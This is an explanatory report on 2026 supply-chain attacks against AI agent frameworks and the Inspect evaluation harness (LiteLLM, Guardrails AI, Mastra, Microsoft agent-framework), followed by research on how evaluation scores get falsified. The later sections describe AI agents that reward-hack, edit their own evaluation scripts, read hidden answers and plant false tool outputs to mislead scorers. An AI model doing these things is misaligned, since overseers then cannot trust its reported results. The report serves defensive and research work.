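# Supply-chain attacks on AI agent frameworks and safety evaluation tools

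## How agent frameworks and evaluation tools depend on shared packages

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that many programs share, and victims install the malicious code themselves when they next install or update one of those programs. Most of the components discussed here are packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers download rather than write themselves.

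AI agents, in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, searching the web or calling other software, consist largely of shared packages. So do the programs that test whether a model is safe to release. An attacker who poisons one package can run code inside every agent and every test that installs it. That code runs in the same environment that holds the passwords and keys these systems need and, in a test, the code that computes the result.

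### From source code to an installed copy

Inspect is a free Python package for testing language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops it with Meridian Labs. It reaches a user's computer the way Python packages usually do, a process that *The Packaging Flow* in the Python Packaging User Guide divides into a few steps.

The developers keep the source code on the hosting site GitHub. A configuration file gives the package's name and version and specifies a build tool, which usually turns the source into two files for distribution. The source distribution contains the code a user's machine needs to build the package, while the wheel contains only finished files and needs no building. The UK AI Security Institute's release page lists a 46.9 MB source distribution and a 36.4 MB wheel for version 0.3.231 of Inspect, which came out on 30 May 2026.

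Both files then go to a package registry, a public service that distributes packages. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, far too many for anyone to read before they go live, so security depends heavily on the credential a developer uses to upload, meaning a password, key or token that gives access to a system. PyPI's traditional credential is an API token, which stays valid until its owner revokes it, and a thief can publish under the project's name until somebody notices. With the newer method, trusted publishing, PyPI accepts uploads from one named automated process and gives that process a token that expires after 15 minutes, according to its documentation. A little over 20% of uploads in 2025 used trusted publishing, according to PyPI's (2025) review of the year. Inspect 0.3.231 did not use it, and DepScope's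 *inspect-ai* (2026), a third-party listing, still gave "API token" as Inspect's publishing method in July.

Many projects use a build platform, an automated service such as GitHub Actions that fetches the source code, runs the build tool and often uploads the finished package. Anyone who controls that service or can change its instructions can publish a package that differs from the public source code.

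Users install a package with one command to pip, Python's standard installer. pip downloads the wheel and unpacks it into the folder where Python looks for installed code. If no wheel suits the machine, pip uses the source distribution instead and may run a build step, so code chosen by the package's publisher can run during installation, before anyone has used the package. PyPI also publishes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the user received the file that somebody uploaded, but not where that file came from. That information is called provenance, a record of the source code, build platform and process that produced the package.

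pip then repeats all this for the package's dependencies, the other packages that it needs in order to run, and for the dependencies of those. Packages that arrive in this indirect way are transitive dependencies. The user did not choose them and may never have heard of them. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Arafat of ten package ecosystems, in which a single declared dependency expanded to a median of 8–10 transitive packages. The same mechanism works in the other direction: one malicious package can pass its risk on to thousands of projects further down the chain, as *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes.

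### Agent frameworks and model gateways

A language model on its own turns text into text. An agent framework is a library that connects the model to tools, memory and other models so that it can carry out a task. The framework sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line and web search. If the model requests a tool, the framework runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

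Many agent frameworks depend on one another. *ADK Arena* (2026) mapped the links among 51 frameworks and found 33 that depended on another framework or had one depending on them. Fourteen used LangChain and ten used LlamaIndex. In about 74% of the links, one framework's code loads another without listing it as a dependency, so anyone who checks only the declared dependencies will miss most of the links. The frameworks also depend on general-purpose packages. The most important is pydantic, which checks that data has the expected form; a breaking change in it would reach 75% of the ecosystem. That figure measures exposure to accidents, but a malicious release would spread through the same links to whoever installed it.

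A model gateway sits between these programs and the companies that run the models. Each provider has its own interface and keys, and a gateway such as LiteLLM offers one interface to all of them and handles the keys. *LiteLLM AI Proxy*, a planning page from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a typical use, in which the gateway would check every request from the university's applications against a budget and then route it to a model on Azure, Databricks or a local cluster.

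Evaluators use gateways too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has built its own, called Middleman. According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, Inspect's model calls go through this gateway, which checks the caller's permissions, picks the provider, handles retries and renews access tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) dates Inspect's dedicated connection to LiteLLM gateways to 25 September 2026. Gateways appeal to attackers because they hold many keys in one place and every prompt and reply passes through them. Attackers have already poisoned LiteLLM's own package.

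### One test item in Inspect

Inspect is an evaluation harness, which is software that gives a model test tasks, records what it does and computes scores. Much safety testing now runs on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial and now uses it to build all its new evaluations. METR has also built its evaluation platform on Inspect. The *inspect-ai* page on pepy.tech counted about 3.7 million downloads in 30 days in the summer of 2026, but that total includes automated systems that reinstall the package for every run, so it is a poor measure of the number of users.

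The guide to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* includes a small capture-the-flag test, in which the model must find a hidden string of text, the flag, on a practice computer. Each item in the test starts as a dataset entry with an input (the challenge) and a target (the correct flag). Inspect can load the dataset from a file on the user's machine or directly from Hugging Face, a public hosting site for models and data.

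Inspect passes the input to a solver, the part that produces an answer. A solver can be as simple as a single call to the model, but the one in this test is an agent that runs the loop of reasoning, tool use and observation and has three attempts at the flag. On every turn, Inspect sends the conversation to the model's provider. This typically requires another package, such as the one OpenAI or Anthropic publishes for its own models, and an API key that the user has stored in the program's environment variables, where any code in the program can read it. When the model's output calls for a shell command, Inspect runs the command in a sandbox and returns the result to the model. The sandbox here is a Docker container, which isolates the model's commands from the rest of the machine.

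After the model submits an answer, a scorer decides whether it passes. In this test, an answer passes if it contains the target flag. Inspect then writes a log with the conversation and the score, which the user can open in a viewer. People who were not present at the run have to rely on that log or on a table of figures computed from it.

Free-form answers need a more elaborate scorer. An older introduction to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* uses short stories to test whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. In one story, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must say where she will look for it. The target is "pantry", but a model may include that word in a paragraph of reasoning, so the scorer uses a language model to judge whether the answer matches. By default the model under test grades itself, though the user can choose another.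 Either way, the score depends on another model call, which goes through the same packages and perhaps the same gateway as the answer.

### What Inspect brings with it

The page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, lists 41 required dependencies, which every user installs. Few have anything to do with AI. For example, httpx makes web requests, numpy does arithmetic on arrays, boto3 connects to Amazon's cloud, rich and textual draw the terminal display, and zstandard compresses files. The list also includes Pydantic.

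The number of requirements changes slowly. Four months earlier, the page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) listed 39. New versions come out quickly, with sixteen more version numbers by the end of October. Of the 41 requirements, only the one for the file-access package fsspec sets an upper limit on the version. The rest accept any later release except a few that the developers have excluded by number, so a fresh installation will normally fetch the newest version of nearly everything.

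DepScope's July listing for Inspect version 0.3.246 showed a much larger figure, 105 dependencies, but only 40 of those were required at the time. The other 65 entries were optional, and pip installs them only on request. They were packages for particular model providers, such as anthropic, groq and mistralai, and tools for developing Inspect or building its documentation. At least one package, jsonpath-ng, appears in the listing twice. The figure of 41 is therefore a better starting point than 105 for working out what an ordinary installation contains.

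The figure of 41 is a minimum, because working evaluations usually also need a provider's package, and many people install Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) lists 15 required dependencies. One is Inspect itself, five are already on Inspect's list, and nine are new. Some tests need further packages, and some download Docker images. Inspect's log viewer is a web application with its own JavaScript packages, which do not appear in the Python metadata. An older Ecosyste.ms listing shows preact and htm among them.

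The count of 41 excludes transitive dependencies. Multiplying it by Arafat's median of 8–10 gives roughly 330 to 410 packages, which is surely too many because popular packages share many of their dependencies. The true number depends on the machine, the date and the options chosen, so finding it requires listing the packages in a given installation.

### Why one bad package is enough

Operating systems grant permissions to running programs, not to the individual packages inside them. When Python code imports a package, the package's code runs in the same process, under the same user account. It can read any file the user can read, open network connections, see the keys in the environment and change objects in the program's memory. Python has no per-package permissions, like those that control which phone apps can use the camera, so it cannot restrict a compression library to compressing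 data.

In Inspect, the code that draws a progress bar therefore has, in principle, the same access as the code that holds the API key or computes the score. This is still true in the capture-the-flag test, because the Docker container confines the commands the model issues, while Inspect and its dependencies run outside it.

### Takeover and falsification

An attacker with this kind of access can do two kinds of damage. The first is takeover, in which the attacker steals credentials or gains control of a system. The attacker might copy an organisation's API keys, for example, or make an agent act for the attacker with the access its owner gave it. Any software that holds keys faces this danger, and security engineers have long experience with it.

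Falsification means that the score or log from a safety evaluation no longer matches what the model did, and readers have no particular reason to doubt it. This harm is specific to measurement tools, and it matters more when many organisations share one tool, as they do with Inspect.

Accidental bugs give some idea of how little code it takes to make an evaluation produce wrong scores. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, on 6 October 2026 Inspect's developers corrected two standard scorers that had awarded a perfect score whenever clean-up reduced the target to an empty string. Three weeks earlier, they had fixed a bug that marked correct multiple-choice answers as wrong if the model wrapped the letter in certain formatting. In both cases the evaluation still produced a score, but it was wrong for the affected items. An attacker would introduce such errors deliberately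 and would not publish corrections.

A single poisoned package can both steal an organisation's keys and falsify its evaluation scores. The use of stolen keys tends to show up in a bill or an access record, and their owner can revoke them. A false score may leave no such trace outside the evaluation harness, and anyone who relied on it has to rerun the evaluation on clean software. An organisation that has replaced its keys must therefore still check whether its evaluation results from the period of the compromise are sound.

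## What attackers have done to agent software

In 2026 attackers published poisoned versions of at least four packages that developers use to build AI agents or check their output. They hit the model gateway LiteLLM in March, Guardrails AI in May, the agent framework Mastra in June and Microsoft's agent-framework in November. All four were genuine packages with many users. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, most malicious uploads to PyPI are new packages that either imitate a popular name or depend on the attacker persuading people to install them. Users of LiteLLM or Mastra could get the malicious code just by installing or updating the correct package while the poisoned version was available.

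### LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's build platform used to check software for known weaknesses. On 19 March, attackers changed the version labels in one of Trivy's GitHub repositories to point to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's build did not specify an exact version of Trivy, so it fetched the malicious release, which copied the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

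On 24 March the attackers used that token to upload two versions to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway server, while in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started. An attacker used the same startup mechanism against agent-framework in November.

According to Snyk, the code collected API keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that give access to remote machines. It sent them to a server whose address imitated LiteLLM's. It also installed a backdoor that checked every five minutes for new programs to run, and it tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster.

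A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a plug-in for the code editor Cursor that had brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the malware again, and this repeated until his machine ran out of memory and froze. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and posted a public warning at 11:48. The attackers, who also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, tried to bury the discussion by posting 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in under two minutes and using the maintainer's account to close the thread.

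Accounts differ on how long the two versions stayed available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, Snyk about three hours, and PyPI 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the upload records. LiteLLM's figure also fits badly with the rest of the timeline, because McMahon's warning came 69 minutes after the first upload and PyPI received its first report about ten minutes after that. For users checking whether they are affected, LiteLLM gives a much wider window, up to 16:00 UTC, which is safer to use.

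PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 15–20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. From these figures, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs at the time did not pin a version, so they fetched the newest. Users who had pinned an earlier version were not affected, nor was anyone running LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pins its dependencies.

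The number of victims is harder to establish because automated builds inflate download counts. Neither PyPI nor Snyk gives a count of stolen credentials. Snyk lists projects that moved to block the two versions on the same day, including the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands, the experiment tracker MLflow, and the AI monitoring and evaluation tool Phoenix. Those changes show how widely agent and evaluation projects use LiteLLM, but a project that blocked the versions had not necessarily installed them.

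Snyk attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a group active since at least December 2025. The best technical evidence is that researchers at the security company Wiz found the same encryption key in the malicious code from Trivy, LiteLLM and KICS. KICS is another security scanner, which the attackers had poisoned the day before LiteLLM. The Trivy compromise also led to poisoned releases of telnyx, a separate Python package. Those releases stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

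### Guardrails AI

Developers use Guardrails AI, a Python library, to check a model's output before it reaches a user or another program. At about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1. Security researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The upload fell on 12 May in UTC, so a search of server logs by date needs to cover both days.

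NVD's entry does not explain how the attacker gained the right to publish. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, attributes the release to TeamPCP without giving a reason. It classes the code as part of "Mini Shai-Hulud is back", a worm, which is malware that spreads by itself. The worm stole credentials and then inserted itself into every package the credentials let it change, so a developer who installed Guardrails AI could unknowingly infect users of unrelated software. One of the internet addresses that OSV associates with the worm uses the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages.

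The maintainers of Guardrails AI found no requests from the malicious version to their own servers, and no evidence in their logs that user data had left through their systems. These findings do not rule out theft, because a credential stealer normally sends stolen data to the attacker's servers, and the maintainers cannot see that traffic. NVD advises everyone who installed 0.10.1 to replace any credentials that were accessible from the machine.

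### Mastra

Mastra is an open-source agent framework that developers install from npm. Microsoft (2026) gives the fullest account of the attack on it. The attackers took over the npm account of a maintainer who could publish every package in the Mastra family. Microsoft does not report how they got into the account.

The attackers added one new dependency to the Mastra packages and put malicious code in it that ran during installation. The dependency imitated dayjs, a date library with about 57 million weekly downloads. Its first version, published on 16 June, contained only genuine dayjs code. The malicious version followed at 01:01 UTC on 17 June. Makari's *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* reports that 141 Mastra packages were republished with the dependency between 01:15 and 02:00, including the core package, which had 918,000 weekly downloads.

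The publishing record of the main mastra package exposed the attack. An automated process on GitHub had published every earlier version, but a person using an anonymous email service uploaded the new one by hand. The new version also had no matching change in Mastra's public source code. Microsoft's monitoring detected the release at 01:28, eight minutes after it was published. Microsoft reports that the malicious packages are gone from npm and that the attacker can no longer publish, but it doesn't say when either happened, so it is unclear how long the exposure lasted.

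Unlike a credential stealer, the malware gave the attackers lasting remote control of the machine and let them send and run further programs. It also collected browser history and a list of installed applications, and checked for 166 browser extensions that manage cryptocurrency. On high-value targets, Microsoft saw the attackers install a second backdoor and then gain the highest level of access on Windows. Mastra is the only one of the four cases with a public report of attackers working by hand inside victims' systems, although Microsoft does not name the victims or say how many there were.

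On 19 June Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. The group had used the same backdoor and server infrastructure in earlier campaigns. Microsoft also holds it responsible for the April poisoning of Axios, a popular JavaScript package for web requests.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft's agent-framework is a meta-package, which contains very little code of its own and installs the parts of Microsoft's agent toolkit together. On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions on PyPI. *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the times recorded by the security company StepSecurity. Version 1.26.1 went up at 20:35 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:06. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI blocked at 21:16. The two versions were available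 for about 39 minutes in total.

*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (SafeDep, 2026) reports that SafeDep's automated scanner flagged version 1.26.1 after 22 minutes and version 1.26.2 after four. The attacker could still publish after PyPI removed 1.26.1, and the second release contained the same credential stealer under different file names, with some additions.

#### Why the code ran without an import

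Code in a Python package normally runs only when a program imports the package, meaning it loads the package by name. Both malicious releases got around this by placing a .pth file in the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python reads these files every time it starts. They usually list other folders that contain code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import".

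Any Python program that started in that environment, including a test run or pip itself, therefore set off the credential stealer, even if it had nothing to do with agents. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports a warning from the security company JFrog that even uninstalling the package with pip would run the code once more. Applications built on the framework kept working because the malicious releases still installed the genuine core package. So an evaluation team checking for exposure should check every environment where agent-framework was installed, even if no evaluation used it there.

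#### What the attacker obtained

*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), from the security company Wiz, describes a stealer aimed mainly at Microsoft's Azure cloud and at build platforms. It took keys and passwords from the environment variables of running programs and from credential files, including those for OpenAI and Hugging Face. It also requested new access tokens from Azure, and the second release requested them from GitHub's build service too. Some of these requests may have failed. According to KBY Technologies, StepSecurity had not confirmed that any service issued a token, and JFrog found that one of the requests to Azure was malformed.

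The attacker's choice of collection service limited how much stolen data they received. The stealer sent everything to webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect incoming web requests. A free webhook.site address accepts at most 100 requests, rejects later ones without recording them, and expires after seven days. Read reports that the attacker was on the free tier and that the service captured no more than 50 requests, but does not explain why this figure is half the limit. The stealer made only one attempt to send its data each time it ran and had no second destination, so the attacker did not receive anything that webhook.site rejected.

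Fifty requests could still do serious damage, because each could carry the contents of dozens of files and secrets from hundreds of running programs. Probably fewer than 50 machines were affected, since a machine that started Python several times could have sent several requests. The number of installations is unknown. SafeDep puts the package's normal traffic at about 192,000 downloads a month, or roughly 170 in 39 minutes, and some of those downloads would have been older, clean versions. LiteLLM's exposure was far larger, at 119,000 downloads.

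#### The cause and Microsoft's response

Neither the researchers nor Microsoft had publicly established how the attacker got in. Genuine releases of agent-framework include a wheel and a source distribution, and each has a matching release of the core package. The malicious releases were wheels only, with no new core package. Read also found no release of 1.26.1 in the GitHub repository, and concludes that somebody may have built that version outside the normal process and uploaded it directly.

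SafeDep found that PyPI's list of people allowed to publish agent-framework included an account created on the day of the attack. The date suggests that this account uploaded the malicious versions, but only the upload log could confirm it, and neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released that log. It is also unclear how the account got its publishing rights. The Register suggested that an intruder had taken over an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but according to KBY Technologies nobody else had confirmed this.

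The suspicious account could also publish five related packages, and it still had that access on 18 November. Four of the five install automatically with agent-framework 1.26.0, the last clean release, which accepts a wide range of their later versions. If the account had published a malicious release of any of the four, even users who had pinned agent-framework to 1.26.0 would have received it on their next fresh installation. SafeDep found no such release, and Microsoft later said its other Agent Framework packages for Python were unaffected.

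Microsoft published its fullest public statement, Taylor's *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (2026), eight days after the attack. Taylor confirmed that both uploads were unauthorised and contained code that steals credentials, and that this code had never been in the GitHub repository. He told anyone who had installed either version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from a clean image. He told everyone else to stay on 1.26.0 until further notice. Taylor did not give a cause. He said the GitHub repository would remain offline until Microsoft was confident it could restore it safely. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) was still reporting that statement and gave no date for reopening.

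This was the second attack on a Microsoft package on PyPI in six months. In the first, in May, an attacker used a stolen token to publish three malicious versions of durabletask. SafeDep found no code or servers shared between the two attacks, and Read had not linked them either.

### The four cases compared

| | LiteLLM | Guardrails AI | Mastra | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date (UTC) and registry** | 24 March, PyPI | 12 May (11 May Pacific time), PyPI | 17 June, npm | 17 November, PyPI |
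| **Malicious releases** | 2 | 1 | 141 packages, by Makari's count | 2 |
| **Entry point** | Publishing token stolen through the Trivy scanner | Not stated | Hijacked maintainer account | Unconfirmed; a maintainer account created that day is under suspicion |
| **Time online** | 2 h 32 min (PyPI); about 40 min (LiteLLM) | Identified within about 2 h; removal time not stated | Not stated | About 39 min in total |
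| **Discovery** | Developer's machine ran out of memory | Security researchers; method not stated | Unusual manual upload | Automated code scanning |
| **Purpose of the code** | Credential theft, backdoor, spread within clusters | Credential theft, spread to other packages | Remote control, search for cryptocurrency wallets | Credential theft, mainly from Azure and build platforms |
| **Known damage** | Over 119,000 downloads; number of victims unknown | Unknown; maintainers found no sign of data leaving through their own systems | Hands-on intrusion at some high-value targets; number unknown | At most 50 requests captured; number of installations unknown |
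| **Attribution** | TeamPCP | TeamPCP | Sapphire Sleet (North Korea) | No group named in Microsoft's statement |

In the attacks on LiteLLM, Mastra and agent-framework, the attacker gained the right to publish packages and left the project's public source code alone. The malicious code existed only in the packages on PyPI or npm, so a careful reader of the code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong on the day of the attack. There is too little public information to tell whether the same was true of Guardrails AI.

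Detection also seems to have become faster. PyPI received its first report about LiteLLM after 79 minutes, while SafeDep's scanner took 22 minutes and then four to detect agent-framework. These figures measure slightly different things, and one comparison doesn't establish a trend. An automated build can still install a package and have its keys stolen within four minutes.

### What the attackers were after

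Three of the four malicious programs were mainly credential stealers. The fourth, Mastra's, focused on remote control and cryptocurrency, but that control would also have let the attackers take any keys on the machine.

Attackers value stolen credentials partly because they can use them to steal more. An attacker who takes a token from one project's build can poison that project and steal its users' tokens in turn, and PyPI expects this cycle to continue for as long as it keeps producing credentials. LiteLLM was compromised this way after Trivy, and the worm in Guardrails AI automated the process. Snyk observes that TeamPCP targeted two security scanners and a model gateway, all of which need broad access to do their work. The attackers may therefore have chosen agent software for the keys it holds rather than out of any particular interest in AI.

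No public account of these four cases describes code that changed an agent's answers or an evaluation score. All four were takeovers as defined in the previous section, with no sign of falsification.

Another package came closer to interfering with an agent's behaviour. OSV's *MAL-2026-12312* (2026) describes an npm package, @agenthub-ai/agent, that kept a connection open to a remote server and passed incoming messages as prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Whoever controlled the server could therefore give instructions to an agent on somebody else's machine. This is still takeover, but it shows that someone has used a package to direct an agent. The package seems to have been malicious from the start, whereas LiteLLM and the others had users who already trusted them.

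### Does the absence of tampering mean anything?

The simplest explanation is that attackers can profit from theft but usually not from falsifying evaluation scores. Anyone who holds an API key can use it, and cryptocurrency is already money. A false score is valuable only to someone with a stake in a particular model, and producing a believable one takes some knowledge of the test. The attackers also seem to have wanted volume, since they poisoned popular packages and took whatever they found on any machine that installed them. Sapphire Sleet's record fits this explanation, as Microsoft describes stealing cryptocurrency as the group's main aim.

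But attacks become public only when somebody notices them, and people noticed some of these because of the theft. SafeDep's scanner flagged agent-framework after finding code that collected credentials and the address it sent them to. LiteLLM's malware crashed a developer's computer. Code that changed an evaluation score would not need to collect or send keys, so a scanner looking for theft would have less to find, and users would have less reason to complain.

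This argument has limits. The manual upload that exposed the Mastra attack and the missing source distribution in the agent-framework releases would have looked just as strange if the new code had altered an agent's answers. Once a release attracts suspicion, several companies usually analyze its code within a day, and they would probably notice code that interfered with scoring. The four cases therefore give some reason to think that a crude attempt to falsify results through a popular package would be discovered.

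They are much less reassuring about an attack on one chosen organisation. The backdoors in LiteLLM and Mastra let the attackers run further programs on infected machines, and anything they did there would leave no trace on PyPI or npm. The published analyses cover the malicious code and the attackers' servers, but not the evaluation results of the organisations that installed the code, which only those organisations can check.

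On balance, profit is enough to explain what these attackers did, and nothing in the four cases points to a hidden campaign against evaluations. But the cases are poor evidence about attackers with a different aim, because most of the detection methods that worked in 2026 looked for stolen credentials or irregular releases, and none compared a reported score with what the model had done.

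## Where a safety evaluation could be falsified

Three parties could falsify an evaluation's score or log. The tested agent can tamper with them using the commands and files the test gives it. The submitter, the company or team that runs the test and reports the score, can tamper because it controls the machines and the evaluation harness. A package attacker can tamper through malicious code that the harness installs and runs.

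Researchers have studied tampering by agents in detail, and a few cases of tampering by submitters are public. No one has reported that any of the four package attacks of 2026 changed a score. The work on agents and submitters is still useful for assessing package attacks, because it shows which parts of an evaluation a score depends on and how those parts fail.

### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

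An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, by exploiting a weakness in how the test works. Researchers call this reward hacking. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, set out seven conditions that a test run must meet before its score means anything, and built a tool of the same name to check them. They call the conditions integrity dimensions:

- Observation integrity (I1): the agent cannot see anything the test is meant to hide, such as the answers.
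- Authority integrity (I2): the agent cannot change anything on the scoring side, such as the scorer's code or settings.
- Handoff integrity (I3): the scorer receives only the work that the agent was supposed to submit.
- Reward provenance (I4): the reported score is the one the scorer produced.
- Failure handling (I5): a crash, a timeout or garbled output never counts as a pass.
- Release and reset integrity (I6): logs and feedback do not leak secrets, and nothing left over from one run affects the next.
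- Semantic adequacy (I7): a pass means that the agent did what the test is supposed to measure.

Zheng and colleagues worked backwards from known cases of reward hacking to find where the agent's influence had entered the score. They also wrote I1 to I6 as a formal model and used a model checker to confirm that safe configurations never break them. This check can't confirm that a real container has the right file permissions, so BenchShield also collects evidence from each run.

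Rules about files and permissions cannot settle I7. In one task, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers on the internet and built its submission from them. The file had the right format and reached the scorer in the permitted way, and the scorer correctly gave it full marks. Only the record of where the agent got its data showed that it had not done the matching itself.

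The rule that a crash counts as a fail needs to change for some safety evaluations. Zheng and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks on which agents try to get a high score. In a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, a low score suggests the model is safer, so counting a crash as a fail makes the model look safer than it is. Evaluators running such tests should record a crashed run as missing.

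### The software behind each stage

Someone securing an evaluation also needs to know which software these conditions depend on. The table shows how a result passes through a typical harness such as Inspect.

| Stage | Software that must be trusted | What must hold | Closest BenchShield dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test data** | Dataset loader, client for the hosting site | The model gets the intended tasks and the scorer gets the right answers, which stay hidden from the model | Observation |
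| **Model connection** | Provider's package, web-request package, any model gateway | Each request reaches the named model, and the reply comes back unchanged | None |
| **Tool environment** | Container software, the container image and the packages in it | Each run starts clean, and the agent cannot reach the scoring side | Observation, authority, reset |
| **Scorer** | Scoring code, the packages it uses, any judge model and the connection to it | A pass depends only on the real submission and means what the test intends | Authority, handoff, failure handling, semantic adequacy |
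| **Log** | The harness's log writer, compression and storage packages | The record is complete and matches what happened | Reward provenance, release |
| **Summary** | Log reader, data-analysis packages | The published figures count every run correctly | Reward provenance, in part |

BenchShield does not cover the model connection because it guards against the tested agent, which is at the far end of that connection and has no reason to impersonate itself. A compromised package could sit in the middle of the connection, as the poisoned LiteLLM releases did. BenchShield also mostly does not cover the summary, because each verdict concerns a single run and cannot show whether somebody left other runs out of the final table.

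The tested agent, the submitter and a package attacker can reach different stages. The agent normally works in the tool environment and affects the scorer only through what it submits or leaves behind. The submitter controls all six stages. A package attacker can reach every stage that runs in the same process as the poisoned package, which in Inspect includes loading the data, calling the model, scoring and writing the log.

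### What BenchShield found

Zheng and colleagues studied real cheating by selecting 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each run and found reward hacking in 314 (69%).

That share doesn't show how often agents normally cheat, because the collection includes runs in which somebody had prompted the agent to look for exploits. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's own evaluation logs in 2025 and found far less cheating. Agents cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and at least 4.8% on an internal benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. These are minimum figures from older models, so current agents could cheat much more often.

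In Zheng and colleagues' collection, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success at 76%, usually after the agent had done some legitimate work. Neither inspecting the environment at the start nor checking only the final answer would have caught the cheating.

BenchShield looks for problems before and during a run. Before the run, it reads the files that define a task and lists the ways an agent could cheat. The researchers compared it with BenchJack, an earlier tool that uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used BenchJack to find 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and to get near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The flaws included answers that the agent could read, scorers that ran the agent's code and judge models that a submission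 could influence.

With five attempts per tool pooled, BenchShield recovered the complete route for 77–100% of the known exploits, depending on the benchmark, and BenchJack for 23–94%. The comparison somewhat favours BenchShield because BenchJack ran with its exploit-building stage switched off and its findings had to fit into BenchShield's categories. Still, Hao Wang and Dawn Song worked on both tools, so the comparison was not between rival groups.

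During a run, BenchShield records events from outside the agent's environment to determine whether the agent used one of those routes. The researchers tested it on 144 runs: 34 honest runs on safe tasks, 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks and 60 exploits. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 runs and was right about 121 of them, or 96%. It wrongly flagged three honest runs as exploits and never certified an exploit as clean.

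A detector that saw only the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. Anyone judging a safety result from a transcript lacks facts such as what the scorer received and where the score came from. A transcript can also contain false entries. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation tried to mislead the scorer and alter records, and that over 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false tool outputs. Investigators saw no successful edit of the original logs.

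Zheng and colleagues also asked how much cheating ordinary isolation would prevent. Running the scorer in a separate environment from the agent was by far the most effective measure. For each of I1 to I4, it closed the exploit route in 82–95% of affected tasks. Running the agent without administrator rights closed about half of the I1 and I2 routes. Blocking internet access closed only 2%, since most exploits were local. None of the measures improved failure handling or semantic adequacy, because those depend on how the scorer interprets a result, not on whether the agent can access the scorer.

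### Agents that could edit their own evaluator

An agent doing machine-learning work often gets a folder of code and an instruction to improve a model's score. If the script that computes the score is in the same folder, the agent can edit it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how often agents do this and what stops them.

In each run, the agent started with a fresh folder containing a training script, an evaluation script and data, and it could propose changes to any file. The agent could cheat by changing the evaluation script or by letting the training code read the held-back test data. The researchers checked whether the evaluation script had changed, compared the reported score with a trusted one, and logged which files the training code opened.

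The experiment used three tasks (credit risk, image classification and judging the sentiment of sentences) and four sets of rules. The first had no protection. The second computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code from outside the folder, the third stopped the training code from reading test data, and the fourth used both protections.

In every unprotected run, a scripted attacker managed both to change the score through the evaluation script and to access the test data. The test used 120 runs for each set of rules and each of two language models. The clean copy stopped the attacker from changing the score through the script but left the test data exposed. Blocking access to the test data left the script open to changes. Only the two defenses together stopped both kinds of cheating. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the detectors never reported cheating.

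The researchers then ran agents without telling them to cheat. These agents changed the evaluation code in half of their runs and never touched the test data. With the clean copy, no tampering succeeded, but the median run was about 25–31% longer.

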